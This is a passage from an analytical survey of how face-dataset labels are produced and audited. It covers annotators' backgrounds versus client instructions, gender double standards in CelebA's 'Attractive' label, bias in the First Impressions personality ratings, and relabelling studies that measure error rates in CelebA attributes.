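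The face project supports the argument less well, because the client and annotators never disagreed. The client decided that there were seven ethnicities, but the email didn't explain what a Latino face looks like, so the annotators had to rely on their own idea of one when assigning the labels. Miceli and colleagues didn't have the pictures labelled again, so it's unknown whether other annotators would have sorted them differently.

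It is also unclear why nobody objected to the list. The annotators may have found the categories natural, but people paid per picture on short deadlines also have good reasons not to raise problems. Anna, an intern who had observed the project, said that the nuances of race and gender were perhaps too complicated to explain to refugees with a different mother tongue. She also suspected that clients preferred a company "that doesn't ask too many questions".

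*Data production dispositif*, a larger 2022 study that Miceli co-wrote, reached a similar conclusion from 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with data workers, managers and the people who commission the work. It found that the instructions present the commissioners' view of the world as normal, and that workers who depend on the income obey them. The documents are valuable evidence because, unlike interviews, they don't depend on anyone's memory or candour.

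### Who gets interviewed

For their 2020 study of two companies, Miceli and colleagues chose firms with a traditional hierarchy because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there, and firms with vulnerable workers because they expected conflicts over power to be more visible. Impact sourcing companies were also the most willing to let them in. The researchers admit all this, but it means they looked for imposed categories where they already expected to find them. Online marketplaces, where the workers for datasets such as FairFace were hired, may work differently.

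In Sofia, the founder proposed the interviewees and assured the researchers that they spoke good English. Most could give only simple answers, and a colleague translated in at least one interview. A freelancer who was picked by the founder and hopes for more work is unlikely to call the client's categories absurd.

Both companies also required non-disclosure agreements, so the clients remain anonymous. The car project's client didn't allow the researchers to publish its labels. Nobody interviewed the client that ordered the face labels, so its reasons for using the seven ethnicities are unknown. The Berlin company was not a customer of any of the labelling firms in the study.

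The twenty-four interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how often it occurs. Managers in Iraq, Kenya and India confirmed that labelling companies commonly have several layers of control, but this doesn't show that the face project was typical. It is a single case with three annotators and a founder who called it one of her most "controversial" jobs.

### The people who labelled CelebA

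Liu and colleagues state in their paper only that a professional labelling company applied the labels. To find out more, Böhlen, Chandola and Salunkhe exchanged about a dozen emails with Ziwei Liu, the first author of that paper, between 9 June and 8 July 2017. They report in *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) that the annotators were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China, who did the work within three months.

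This account rests entirely on Liu's emails, written more than two years after the paper first appeared. Liu was in a good position to know, and the account is compatible with the paper, since the labelling company may have recruited the 50 people. The country and the rough age range are probably right. The exact number could easily be an approximation, and there's no public document to check it against.

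The claims Böhlen and colleagues add to the emails are weaker. They calculate that each annotator had to label about 70 images an hour, making some 50 decisions a minute, and find it unsurprising that errors occurred. But 202,599 images divided among 50 people come to about 4,050 each. Over 90 eight-hour days, that is fewer than six images an hour, or about four decisions a minute. Seventy an hour would be right only if about twelve people had labelled every image, and nobody has reported that. Böhlen and colleagues also describe the annotators as poorly paid but don't give a wage.

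Their experiment with the "Attractive" label has a similar problem. They trained a simple neural network on CelebA and found that it was 97.8% accurate for "Bald" but never better than about 51% for "Attractive", which they took as a sign that attractiveness is unusually hard to learn. But only about 2% of the faces are labelled bald and about half are labelled attractive, so a program that always gave the more common answer would do just as well. A more complex network pretrained on ImageNet reached 76% for "Attractive".

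Böhlen and colleagues also consider how the annotators' culture might have affected the labels. The celebrities mostly fit Western ideals of beauty, which young Chinese people may have absorbed through films and advertising. Or the annotators may have been influenced by *mien shiang*, the Chinese tradition of reading a person's character and fate from the face. These two influences could push the labels in different directions, and Böhlen and colleagues call such ideas speculation.

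### Interviews since 2024

More recent work has also looked at the people who order the labels. In *Products of Positionality*, Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024) interviewed technology workers about how their positionality, meaning their place in society and the view of the world that comes with it, shapes the identity categories used in computer vision. A client's instructions also depend on the views of whoever wrote them. The seven ethnicities in the Sofia email reflect somebody's idea of what kinds of people there are, and that idea is no more neutral than Ali's.

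*The Problems with Proxies* (2024) examined the practices of clients who commission labelling work. It found that some have naive ideas about who their workers are and what they can do, and select them with improvised tests.

For *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collected images and labelled them with identity categories. The workers' own perspectives influenced both tasks, and social biases resulted when the client's instructions didn't take those perspectives into account.

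This seems to contradict the 2020 study, in which instructions largely suppressed the annotators' own views, but both can be true because instructions vary in how much they leave open. An annotator has little choice when following a detailed manual with example pictures, but much more when given only the word "Latino". A vague instruction can therefore impose a category while leaving annotators to decide who belongs in it based on their own assumptions.

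For *Pixels and Weights*, a 2025 sociology dissertation, Engdahl observed computer vision laboratories, including how researchers there construct benchmark datasets. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) deals with labelling for AI alignment, but its design would suit face datasets. The researchers interviewed online workers after an annotation task and asked whether they had considered how their gender, ethnicity or experiences might affect their answers. Researchers can then compare what people say about their labelling with the labels they gave. But the question is leading, and some people will probably find an influence because they were asked for one.

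### The annotator's culture or the client's instructions

If an auditor found that CelebA's annotators chose "Big Nose" far more often for celebrities from one part of the world than for others, the published file would not show why. The annotators may have compared every nose with the ones they had grown up around, or the instructions may have included example pictures in which all the "big" noses belonged to people from that region. The photographs could also be responsible, for instance if more of the ones showing those celebrities were taken from the side.

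More statistics on the same file won't separate the first two explanations because, as far as anyone knows, the same pool of annotators labelled all of CelebA under the same instructions. An auditor would need other data, with faces labelled by different groups under the same instructions to see the effect of the annotators, and by similar people under different instructions to see the effect of the instructions.

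Publishing each annotator's answers would help a little. If two people with the same instructions often labelled noses differently, the instructions must have left room for judgement. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a shared assumption or, just as easily, from a strict manual or a meeting where a manager corrected everyone.

Written instructions can sometimes show who made a labelling choice. The Sofia email, for example, shows that the client left out Middle Eastern people. Miceli and colleagues therefore want clients to record their instructions, how ambiguous cases were resolved, and who decided whether a label was correct. They expect resistance, because keeping these records takes time and some companies regard the information as a trade secret. Where no instructions survive, the remaining option is to have faces labelled again while changing only the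 annotators or only the task. Such experiments have found measurable differences between groups of annotators.

The two explanations can overlap. A client indirectly chooses the annotators by choosing the labelling company. CelebA's makers worked in Hong Kong and its annotators came from mainland China, so the two groups may have shared some ideas about faces that a team in Lagos or Lima would have questioned.

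It still matters which explanation is right, because the remedies differ. If the annotators' background is the problem, a dataset's makers can recruit people from more places, as Meta did for FACET. If the instructions are the problem, many of the new annotators will probably choose the same labels, because they will receive the same instructions.

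## Statistical patterns in published labels

Auditors often can't talk to a dataset's annotators or read their instructions, but they can usually download the labels. In a statistical audit, they look for patterns in those labels, often without using new annotators or even the pictures.

### Counting faces

The simplest audits count the faces in each group. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2023), in *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*, scored the fairness of 52 face datasets and eight sets of chest X-rays. For sex, ethnicity, skin tone and age, they divided the number of groups in the dataset by the number on a fixed list of three sexes, nine ethnicities, six Fitzpatrick skin types and ten age bands. A dataset with only "male" and "female" gets 2/3 for sex at this step. They multiplied each result by a measure of evenness, which is 1 if all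 the groups present are equally large, and summed the four products. They also added 1 point for self-reported labels, 0.67 for labels from software or 0.33 for labels that people assigned from appearance.

The maximum score is therefore 5, but the face datasets averaged 0.90. UTKFace scored highest with 2.71, followed by FairFace with 2.54, while CelebA scored 1.23. The rule on label sources probably put UTKFace first. Its labels came from an algorithm and FairFace's from online workers, and the rule gives algorithmic labels 0.34 points more, which is twice UTKFace's lead. Mittal and colleagues prefer software because it is consistent and people may not be, but they treat this argument about reliability as if it were about validity.

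In 2025, Bahiru and colleagues used most of the same list to audit five datasets before building their own, BalancedFace. They measured balance by dividing the size of the smallest combination of age, race and gender by the size of the largest. A single empty combination should make this score zero. Their list includes "Other" as a gender, for which they had no pictures. BalancedFace still scored higher than the other datasets, so they must have left those combinations out.

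They also report that even FairFace and UTKFace, the two best of the five datasets, lack children under three, people over 70 and Southeast Asians. This can't be right for both, since FairFace has a Southeast Asian category and UTKFace covers ages 0 to 116. Their own results include scores for Southeast Asian faces from models trained on each dataset.

Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, compared datasets with the world's population. They took a random sample of 1,500 CelebA faces and 10,000 computer-generated ones. Three non-experts labelled gender and Fitzpatrick skin type, with types III and IV merged because the labellers could hardly tell them apart, and FairFace software estimated the ages. To account for the software's mistakes, the team replaced a share of its labels, equal to its error rate, with random values drawn from the expected distribution.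 This makes bias harder to detect, but they accepted this to avoid false alarms that might put people off using the test.

Even so, people aged 40 to 59 were the only adults whose share in CelebA matched their share of the world population. Of the women, 73% were in their twenties, compared with 36% of the men. No true ages were available to check these figures. A second program agreed with the FairFace software on the age group of only 73% of the generated faces. The FairFace software had also learnt from labels that online workers assigned by eye, so if those workers underestimated the ages of women in makeup, the software may too.

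Audits that count labels rely on the dataset's own categories, so they can't show whether those categories are sound. The number of Latino faces depends on whom the annotators called Latino, and relabelling half of them "White" would change the totals without revealing an error. An auditor with a longer list of categories can notice that one is missing, but that list then becomes the standard. The Radboud database, whose two racial groups reflect the Netherlands, would score poorly against a list of nine ethnicities. Balancing a dataset by race, age and gender also doesn't correct evaluative labels such as "Attractive", which annotators could still apply by one standard to women and another to men.

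### Who is "Attractive" in CelebA

In CelebA's training images, 67.91% of the faces labelled female are also labelled "Attractive", compared with 27.93% of those labelled male, according to *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022). Researchers have often used this gap to test methods for removing bias. *Fairness GAN* (2018) treats the label like a hiring decision, with women as the group hired more often. But the higher rate does not by itself show that CelebA favours women.

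*Beyond Identity* (2020) found that the label goes mostly to young women with makeup and accessories. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Sieun Park and Yuanmo He of the London School of Economics later examined whether the same looks count equally for both sexes. Here, "women" and "men" mean faces labelled as such.

They first calculated the correlation r between every two of the 39 attributes other than "Attractive", over all the images. A correlation of 1 means that two labels always occur together, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one occurs exactly when the other doesn't. They turned each correlation into a distance:

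d = (1 − r) / 2

"Heavy Makeup" and "Wearing Lipstick" have a correlation of 0.802, which gives a distance of 0.10, while "Heavy Makeup" and "Male" have a correlation of −0.667 and a distance of 0.83. A clustering program then started with each attribute in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups with the smallest average distance between them. Park and He settled on seven clusters because further splits made the groups only slightly more compact.

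The first cluster has 16 attributes, including "Young", "Heavy Makeup", "Wearing Earrings", "Smiling" and "No Beard". The sixth has 14, including "Gray Hair", "Bald", "Mustache", "Chubby", "Wearing Necktie" and "Male". The others are much smaller.

Next they assigned each image to the cluster of which it had the largest fraction. A face with 8 of the first cluster's 16 attributes and 2 of the sixth's 14 goes to the first. They then fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts the logarithm of the odds of a label, where the odds are p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

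log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b(cluster) + g × male + c(cluster) × male

Here a is the value for women in the first cluster, b is the effect for women of being in another cluster, and g is the difference between men and women in the first cluster. The last term in the equation is the important one because it lets a cluster's effect differ between women and men.

For women in the first cluster the log odds are 1.081, which gives a probability of 0.747. For men they are 1.081 − 2.008 = −0.927, or 0.284. The sixth cluster takes off 3.854 for women, leaving −2.773 and a probability of 0.059. Men also lose 3.854 but get 2.571 back, which leaves −2.209 and a probability of 0.099. The coefficients give the following probabilities for all seven clusters:

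| Cluster | Women labelled "Attractive" | Men labelled "Attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Youth, makeup, jewellery, smiling | 0.747 | 0.284 |
| 2. Brown hair, bangs | 0.604 | 0.404 |
| 3. Pale skin | 0.779 | 0.497 |
| 4. Narrow eyes, blurry image | 0.270 | 0.100 |
| 5. Black hair, straight hair, bushy eyebrows | 0.642 | 0.393 |
| 6. Ageing, facial hair, body size, necktie | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| 7. Hat | 0.346 | 0.135 |

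Between the first cluster and the sixth, women's odds of getting the label fall by a factor of about 47 and men's by a factor of about 3.6. Park and He consider this consistent with a double standard, in which women get the label more often but their chances depend more on looking young and feminine.

The overall rates hide this because the sixth cluster contains hardly any women. The paper doesn't give their number, but it can be worked out from the regression. The odds of these women being labelled attractive are 1 to 16, and the standard error of their coefficient is 0.390. The square of that error, 0.152, is almost exactly 1 divided by the number of women with the label plus 1 divided by the number without it. Seven women with the label and 112 without it fit both conditions, since 1/7 + 1/112 = 0.152, so the cluster must contain 119 pictures of women. CelebA has about 118,000 pictures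 of women, so even if all 119 had been labelled attractive, the overall rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points.

With so few pictures, it isn't clear that women in the sixth cluster get the label less often than men. At the men's rate, about 12 of the 119 pictures of women would have had it, and the actual 7 could easily be chance. The steeper fall for women is much better supported. Even if 14 of the pictures had had the label, women's odds would have dropped by a factor of 22. However, the regression treats every picture as independent, and CelebA has about twenty of each celebrity, so the 119 pictures may show only a few dozen women or fewer.

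These women also aren't typical older women, because of how the images were assigned to clusters. A grey-haired woman in glasses who smiles and wears lipstick and earrings has two attributes from the sixth cluster and four from the first, counting "No Beard", so she goes into the first, the youth-and-makeup cluster. A woman goes into the sixth only if she has several of its attributes and very few from other clusters. Some of the 119 may also be mislabelled men. The hat cluster has only one attribute, so anyone in a hat matches it fully and is assigned to it, however much makeup they wear.

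Park and He warn that the cluster contains few women and that its effect overlaps heavily with other terms in the regression. They found a similar pattern when they repeated the analysis with "Male" left out of the clustering. Only 255 of the 21,030 images in the new ageing cluster showed women. They don't claim that an annotator would have judged the same face differently if it had belonged to a man.

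Some of the smaller results depend on the scale. Hats lower the log odds of getting the label nearly twice as much for women as for men, which the paper counts as a stronger penalty for women. But the probability falls by about half for both, from 0.747 to 0.346 for women and from 0.284 to 0.135 for men. The gender difference for the cluster with narrow eyes and blurry images also depends on the scale. The results for hair hold on either scale. Women with brown or black hair as their main feature get the label less often than women in the first cluster, while men with those features get it more often than men in the first cluster. This might mean that men are less likely to get the label if they look feminine.

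### What the models add, and pale skin

Park and He also trained XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, to predict "Attractive" from the other 39 attributes. It was 79% accurate on 40,520 test images. They then used SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the individual attributes. "Young", "Heavy Makeup" and "Smiling" generally raised the prediction, while "Chubby", "Gray Hair" and "Male" lowered it. In separate models for each sex, smiling, lipstick and an oval face raised the prediction for women and lowered it for men. "Chubby" and "Receding Hairline" lowered it for women but not for men. XGBoost used only the labels, not the pictures, so these results are a second summary of the same label file, though they don't depend on the clusters.

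The two methods give different results for "Pale Skin". In the regression, it raises the probability from 0.284 to 0.497 for men but only from 0.747 to 0.779 for women. In the SHAP analysis, its effect is mostly positive for women and small and mixed for men. The clusters group all pale faces together regardless of their other attributes, so pale men may score well because they are also younger or better lit than other men. SHAP assigns part of the effect to those other attributes.

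Park and He conclude that neither result proves colourism, a preference for lighter skin within or between ethnic groups. "Pale Skin" is a yes-or-no label that nobody has validated against actual skin tone, and a bright flash could be enough for a photo to receive it.

A second program, the neural network ResNet-18, learnt to predict "Attractive" from the pictures. It was most accurate for older men (those without the "Young" label), at 92%, but its average precision was lowest for them, at 0.40 compared with 0.95 for young women. Average precision measures how well a program ranks faces with a label above those without it. The high accuracy means little because few older men are labelled "Attractive". Average precision also tends to be lower for rare labels, so the 0.40 doesn't prove that the program was worse at ranking older men.

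Finally, they mapped which parts of the picture influenced the network, using the 64 highest-scoring faces in each group. The influential parts were mainly the area around the nose and mouth for young women and the upper forehead for older men. These maps can't show whether the network responded to hair, wrinkles or light.

### Personality at first sight

A similar pattern appears in First Impressions, a dataset of 10,000 YouTube clips, each about 15 seconds long, of people talking to the camera. Online workers watched two clips at a time and chose who seemed, for instance, friendlier or better organised. Their answers became scores for five personality traits and for whether the speaker should get a job interview. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026) used 1,104 of the clips to test whether AI models can judge personality, treating the personality scores as the correct answers.

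Jacques Junior, Lapedriza and colleagues (2021), in *Person Perception Biases Exposed*, were the first to analyse the workers' original choices for about 345,000 pairs of clips. When a man and a woman appeared together, the workers chose the woman as more extraverted in 55.3% of cases and as the better interview candidate in 51.8%. They preferred White speakers to Black speakers for the interview in 53.0% of cases. These gaps are small, but with this many pairs the largest are unlikely to be due to chance.

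Some of the differences might reflect how the speakers behaved. According to *Normalise for Fairness* (2022), women score slightly higher than men on extraversion in personality questionnaires, and higher on agreeableness and neuroticism. The workers' choices match this pattern only for extraversion. Workers saw almost no difference in agreeableness, and they chose women slightly more often as emotionally stable, which is the opposite of neurotic.

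The team then looked at attractiveness and age, using only pairs of white speakers of the same sex. Annotators favored the more attractive person, and this advantage grew with the difference in looks, especially between two women. They generally favored older men over younger men, except on extraversion and openness to experience, but usually favored the younger of two women. This resembles the double standard in CelebA, though the annotators were different people answering different questions.

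The evidence is weaker than it looks because software estimated both age and attractiveness. When tested on another dataset, the age software was off by seven years on average. The attractiveness software was trained on ratings by 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27, so "more attractive" here means closer to their taste. The origin of the gender and ethnicity labels is also uncertain. Jacques Junior and colleagues write that they were crowdsourced, but *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) attributes them to two of the dataset's curators.

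The published scores come from a model that gives each clip a number, and the difference between two clips' numbers predicts how often workers would choose one over the other. Jacques Junior and colleagues found that this step magnified the biases in the workers' choices. Workers had chosen the woman as more extraverted in 55.3% of the pairs of a woman and a man, but women had the higher extraversion score in 61.6% of those pairs and men in 36.7%, with ties in the rest. In pairs of a White and a Black speaker, the White speaker had the higher interview score in 56.8% and the Black speaker in 41.4%.

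Part of this increase comes from the way of counting. If workers chose the woman 55% of the time in every mixed pair, the model would give every woman a slightly higher score than every man, so women would be ahead in 100% of pairs. The scores would still describe the workers' choices correctly, because the gap between them would be tiny. The magnification matters to someone who ranks people by score, such as an employer who invites only the top candidate, but much less to someone who considers the size of the gap.

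### Biased photographs or biased annotators

These patterns don't show whether the bias came from the annotators or the pictures. Suppose a dataset contains 100 photographs of older women and 100 of older men, and annotators call someone attractive only if the photograph is flattering. The invented numbers below show two ways of getting the same published labels.

| | Older women | Older men |
|---|---|---|
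| **If the photographs are biased:** flattering ones | 10 | 30 |
| Of these, labelled "Attractive" | 10 | 30 |
| **If the annotators are biased:** flattering photographs | 30 | 30 |
| Of these, labelled "Attractive" | 10 | 30 |
| **Published number of "Attractive" labels** | 10 | 30 |

In the first case, the annotators treated everyone alike, but whoever chose the pictures picked fewer flattering ones of women. In the second, the pictures were equally flattering, but the annotators did not apply the label to two-thirds of the flattering pictures of women. An auditor who has only the published numbers can't tell the cases apart. Checking the photographs helps only if people can agree on which ones are flattering, and that is also an evaluative label.

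Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, assume that true labels exist and model two ways of distorting the data. Label bias changes some of the labels, and selection bias removes some of the items, in both cases with a probability that depends only on the true label and the group. They then work out which kind of bias could have produced a given dataset if the true rates were equal for both groups.

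Selection bias could explain why CelebA labels 68% of its pictures of women attractive but only 28% of its pictures of men. Suppose annotators would call half of all the celebrity photographs on the web attractive, for both women and men. A collector could reach CelebA's rates by keeping every attractive picture of a woman and 47% of the others, and every unattractive picture of a man and 39% of the attractive ones. But it's hard to see why anyone would discard most of the attractive pictures of men.

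Label bias can sometimes be ruled out as the only cause of a gap between groups. In an invented example from Favier and colleagues, 45 of 63 men and 10 of 37 women have a positive label. All the men with a doctorate have it, and none of those with only a bachelor's degree do. If changes depended only on sex and the true label, either none of the men's labels changed or, absurdly, all of them did. Setting aside the absurd case, the men's true rate is 71%. Of the 9 women with a doctorate, 6 have the positive label, so women with a true positive label must have kept it at least two-thirds of the time. At most 15 of the 37 women, or 41%, can therefore have had a true positive label, so label bias alone can't have produced these numbers from equal true rates.

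This test is of little use for "Attractive", because the label has no true value that annotators could have distorted, and nobody knows whether the rates should be equal. A double standard about ageing also makes bias depend on age, which breaks the assumption that it depends only on sex and the true label.

Independent evidence suggests that selection plays a part. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) used public biographies to calculate celebrities' ages in dated photographs. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in about 450,000 pictures from the film site IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. Biased annotators can't explain the gap, because nobody had to guess these ages. The study didn't include CelebA, but CelebA also consists of celebrity pictures from the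 web, so the result makes the large share of young women that Lafargue and colleagues found in it more believable. The gap may exist because websites use younger pictures of women or because actresses' careers peak earlier.

The annotators may still have been unfair to the older women who did get into the dataset. Guilbeault and colleagues also found that the women in UTKFace are labelled about five years younger than the men, but an algorithm estimated those ages, so the gap could come from the pictures, the algorithm or both.

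## Labelling the same faces again

An auditor can test how far a label depends on the people who assigned it by asking new annotators to label the same photographs. Because both sets of labels describe the same pictures, any differences must come from the annotators, their instructions or carelessness.

*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) reports three tests on CelebA. Two used new annotators, and one used faces that the original annotators had unknowingly labelled twice.

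### Two new annotators

For the first test, two people independently labelled 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA faces for all 40 attributes. They agreed at least 95% of the time on 12 attributes. They disagreed about "Eyeglasses" on only three faces, all of which had glasses pushed up onto the head. But they disagreed about "High Cheekbones" on 512 faces, "Pointy Nose" on 490 and "Oval Face" on 466, about as often as if each had tossed a coin. On 377 faces, one of them chose "Attractive" and the other didn't.

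The 95% threshold makes labels for rare attributes look more reliable than they are. The annotators disagreed about "Bald" on 18 faces and about "Mouth Slightly Open" on 17, so the two labels look equally reliable. According to Lingenfelter (2021), in *Face Captioning Using Prominent Feature Recognition*, a master's thesis from the University of Nevada, about half of CelebA's faces have the "Mouth Slightly Open" label and only 2.1% have "Bald". If the new annotators used the labels at those rates, kappa was about 0.97 for "Mouth Slightly Open" and 0.56 for "Bald". These are estimates, because Wu and colleagues report how often the two annotators disagreed but not how often each applied the labels.

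The two annotators agreed on 82% of the labels across all 40 attributes. Lingenfelter found that 77% of CelebA's labels are "no", so two annotators would often agree by chance.

The same problem affects an attempt to use software as the second annotator. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (Lu and Zhong, 2024) used a model that answers questions about pictures to label 1,000 CelebA images, and its answers matched the original labels 79.5% of the time. A program that always answered "no" would have done nearly as well. Lu and Zhong then asked two reviewers to label the disputed cases. On "Attractive", the reviewers agreed with the original label 298 times and with the model's 111 times, but across all attributes they favoured the original labels on 20 and the model's on 20.

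### The same face twice

The same photograph often appears on several websites with different brightness or other edits, so CelebA contains many photographs more than once. Wu and colleagues used face recognition software to find very similar pictures of the same celebrity, then checked them by eye and kept 5,068 pairs of true duplicates. If the original annotators had been perfectly consistent, both pictures in a pair would have the same labels.

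They measured inconsistency by dividing the number of pairs with different labels by the number that would differ if someone had assigned the label at random, at the same overall rate:

inconsistency = pairs that differ / (all pairs × 2 × p × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of the pictures that have the label. A score of 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means random labelling.

Of the 10,136 pictures, 5,650 are labelled "Attractive", so p is 0.557. Two random labels would differ with probability 2 × 0.557 × 0.443 = 0.493, or in about 2,501 of the 5,068 pairs. The labels actually differ in 482 pairs, which gives a score of 482 / 2,501 = 0.193. The paper's text describes the denominator as the number of pairs expected to agree, but that would give 0.188, and only the number expected to differ reproduces the published results. Subtracting the score from 1 gives Fleiss's kappa, here 0.81.

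| Attribute | Disagreements between the new annotators (1,000 faces) | Duplicate pairs with different original labels (5,068 pairs) | Inconsistency of the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 0.022 |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 17 | 178 | 0.070 |
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.136 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.193 |
| Oval Face | 466 | 535 | 0.290 |
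| Pointy Nose | 490 | 860 | 0.425 |

"Pointy Nose" did badly in both tests. "High Cheekbones" is stranger, because the new annotators did about as well as if they had guessed, yet the original labels are more consistent than those for "Attractive" or even "Wearing Necktie" (0.152), so the original annotators could not have been guessing. They may have followed a rule that the new annotators didn't share, but this is an inference, since nobody has published the original instructions.

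The rule for "High Cheekbones" may have had more to do with smiling than with bones, as 85.6% of the faces with this label are also labelled "Smiling". Lingenfelter's comparison of different photographs of the same celebrity also suggests this. The average kappa between them was 0.98 for "Male", but only 0.32 for "High Cheekbones" and 0.26 for "Smiling". Cheekbones don't change from one photograph to the next, so a label based on bone structure should have been more consistent.

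The labelling company may have given all the pictures of a given celebrity to the same annotator, which would explain at least part of the consistency. In that case, the duplicates would only show that individual annotators tend to be consistent in their own labelling.

An earlier check also makes it less likely that the rule was private. Terhörst and colleagues, in *MAAD-Face* (2020), gave three evaluators 50 faces with each CelebA label and 50 without it. The evaluators' answers matched the original labels for 88% of the faces on "High Cheekbones" and 83% on "Pointy Nose", but only 62% on "Oval Face". Terhörst and colleagues warn that these figures reflect the opinions of three people, but 88% is hard to explain by chance. Perhaps one of Wu and colleagues' annotators looked at bone structure and the other at the position of the cheeks in the picture, so they would disagree even if each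 followed a sensible rule.

### Errors and different definitions

Wu and colleagues limited their third test to the 12 attributes on which the new annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. For each attribute, two people labelled at least 500 faces marked "yes" in CelebA and at least 500 marked "no". The pair discussed any disagreements until they agreed, and Wu and colleagues treated the resulting labels as correct.

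| Attribute | Wrong among CelebA's "yes" labels | Wrong among CelebA's "no" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Wearing Necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Wearing Necktie | 30.0% | 1.0% |
| Wearing Hat | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| No Beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |

The paper's abstract swaps the two rates for "Mouth Slightly Open". It also mentions error rates "as high as 40%", although the rate for "Goatee" is higher.

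Some of these errors depend on which version of the picture the new annotators saw. CelebA has an original and a cropped version, and Wu and colleagues used the cropped one. Lingenfelter checked 400 faces labelled "Wearing Necklace" and judged the label wrong for 102 of them. For another 86, the label was right but the necklace lay entirely outside the crop. Counting both groups as errors gives 47%, fairly close to Wu and colleagues' 55.8%. The original annotators probably saw the full photographs, so those 86 labels were probably not mistakes on their part.

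Other errors are disagreements about where a category begins. For "Mouth Slightly Open", Lingenfelter found 21.5% of the "no" labels and 1.3% of the "yes" labels wrong. Wu and colleagues found almost the same rates, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The original annotators consistently gave the label to wide-open mouths but were erratic about slightly open ones, despite the label's name. Wu and colleagues corrected this attribute for the whole dataset, partly by hand and partly with software, and the share of faces with the label rose from 48% to 63%. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used the corrected labels and reports that the original mistakes correlate with "Smiling", "Blurry" and "High Cheekbones", so they weren't random.

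The necktie mistakes look more like the result of an assumption. Lingenfelter found no tie on 56 of the 400 people with the "Wearing Necktie" label. All 56 were men, and most wore a collared shirt and a coat. The annotators may have seen a man in formal clothes and assumed he wore a tie. Lingenfelter suggests that they misunderstood a set of reference pictures, which is also possible. The absence of women among the 56 proves little, because few women would have this label.

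Evaluative and comparative labels are harder to check, because nobody can say for certain that a nose isn't big. Lingenfelter measured the parts of the face in about 85,000 frontal pictures, using software that outlines them. Lips labelled "Big" covered 343 pixels on average, compared with 294 for other lips, but sizes within each group typically varied by about 75 pixels, so the groups overlapped heavily.

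Men were 2.9 times as likely as women to have the "Big Nose" label, although a randomly chosen man's nose was larger than a randomly chosen woman's only 54.3% of the time. Roughly a fifth of faces have the label. If nose sizes follow a bell curve, such a small difference would make men only about 1.2 times as likely as women to have a nose in the largest fifth. Size here means the area of the nose seen from the front, which doesn't show how far it sticks out, so part of the gap in labels could reflect a real difference. But the annotators may also have thought of big noses as a male feature.

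Lingenfelter found that 6.78% of CelebA's images have contradictory labels, such as straight and wavy hair, or baldness and a fringe. At least one label in each of these pairs must be wrong, however the attributes are defined. Lingenfelter, Davis and Hand later published the study as *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022), which estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels.

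Thyagarajan et al. (2023), in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, put the number at over 30,000 images, less than half as many. Their automatic method relies on a trained classifier, so, like the model-based check in FairFace, it would tend to miss mistakes that the annotators made consistently, such as the imaginary neckties.

### What counts as a hat

The new annotators disagreed about "Wearing Hat" on 14 faces, mostly because one counted a scarf, visor or other head covering as a hat and the other didn't. A more detailed definition would reduce this ambiguity, as Wu and colleagues say, but whoever writes it must decide what counts as a hat, and that depends on custom. In a country where many women cover their hair for religious reasons, few people would call a headscarf a hat. Someone who rarely sees one might tick "Wearing Hat" because the list has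 no better label. CelebA's annotators may also have read the attribute names in Chinese, and the Chinese word for "hat" may not cover exactly the same things.

Lingenfelter counted hoods and bandanas as hats, and found 14 wrong labels among 400 faces marked "yes" and 9 among 400 marked "no". Without counting them as hats, the numbers were 26 and 5. So 12 of the faces marked "yes" had a hood or bandana, compared with 4 of those marked "no". But the "no" group is more than twenty times as large, so across the whole dataset the samples imply about 250 faces with a hood or bandana marked "yes" and about 1,900 marked "no". The original annotators probably didn't think of a hood as a hat, though the second figure is very rough because it is based on only four faces.

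A written definition can make annotators agree. In *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues replaced CelebA's few beard labels with 22 detailed ones, including some for hair that the picture doesn't show, and applied them to a new set of 37,565 faces. Their manual defines the chin area, for example, as the part between vertical lines drawn down from the outer corners of the eyes. A new annotator who had the manual but not the existing labels matched them 94.05% of the time on 1,000 faces. Many of the labels are rare, which pushes this figure up. More importantly, the agreement shows that people can follow the manual, but a barber in Cairo might still divide beards differently.

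### Relabelling facial expressions

Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) built AffectNet, a large set of faces labelled with expressions, by entering 1,250 phrases in six languages into three search engines. They started from English phrases such as "furious young lady" and had native speakers of the other languages write their own versions. Twelve trained annotators at the University of Denver then labelled 450,000 of the faces, mostly with one annotator per face.

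To measure agreement, Mollahosseini and colleagues had two annotators label 36,000 faces independently. The annotators gave the same label to 60.7% of them. They agreed most about happy faces and images that weren't real faces, such as drawings, and hardly at all about expressions that fitted none of the eight available categories.

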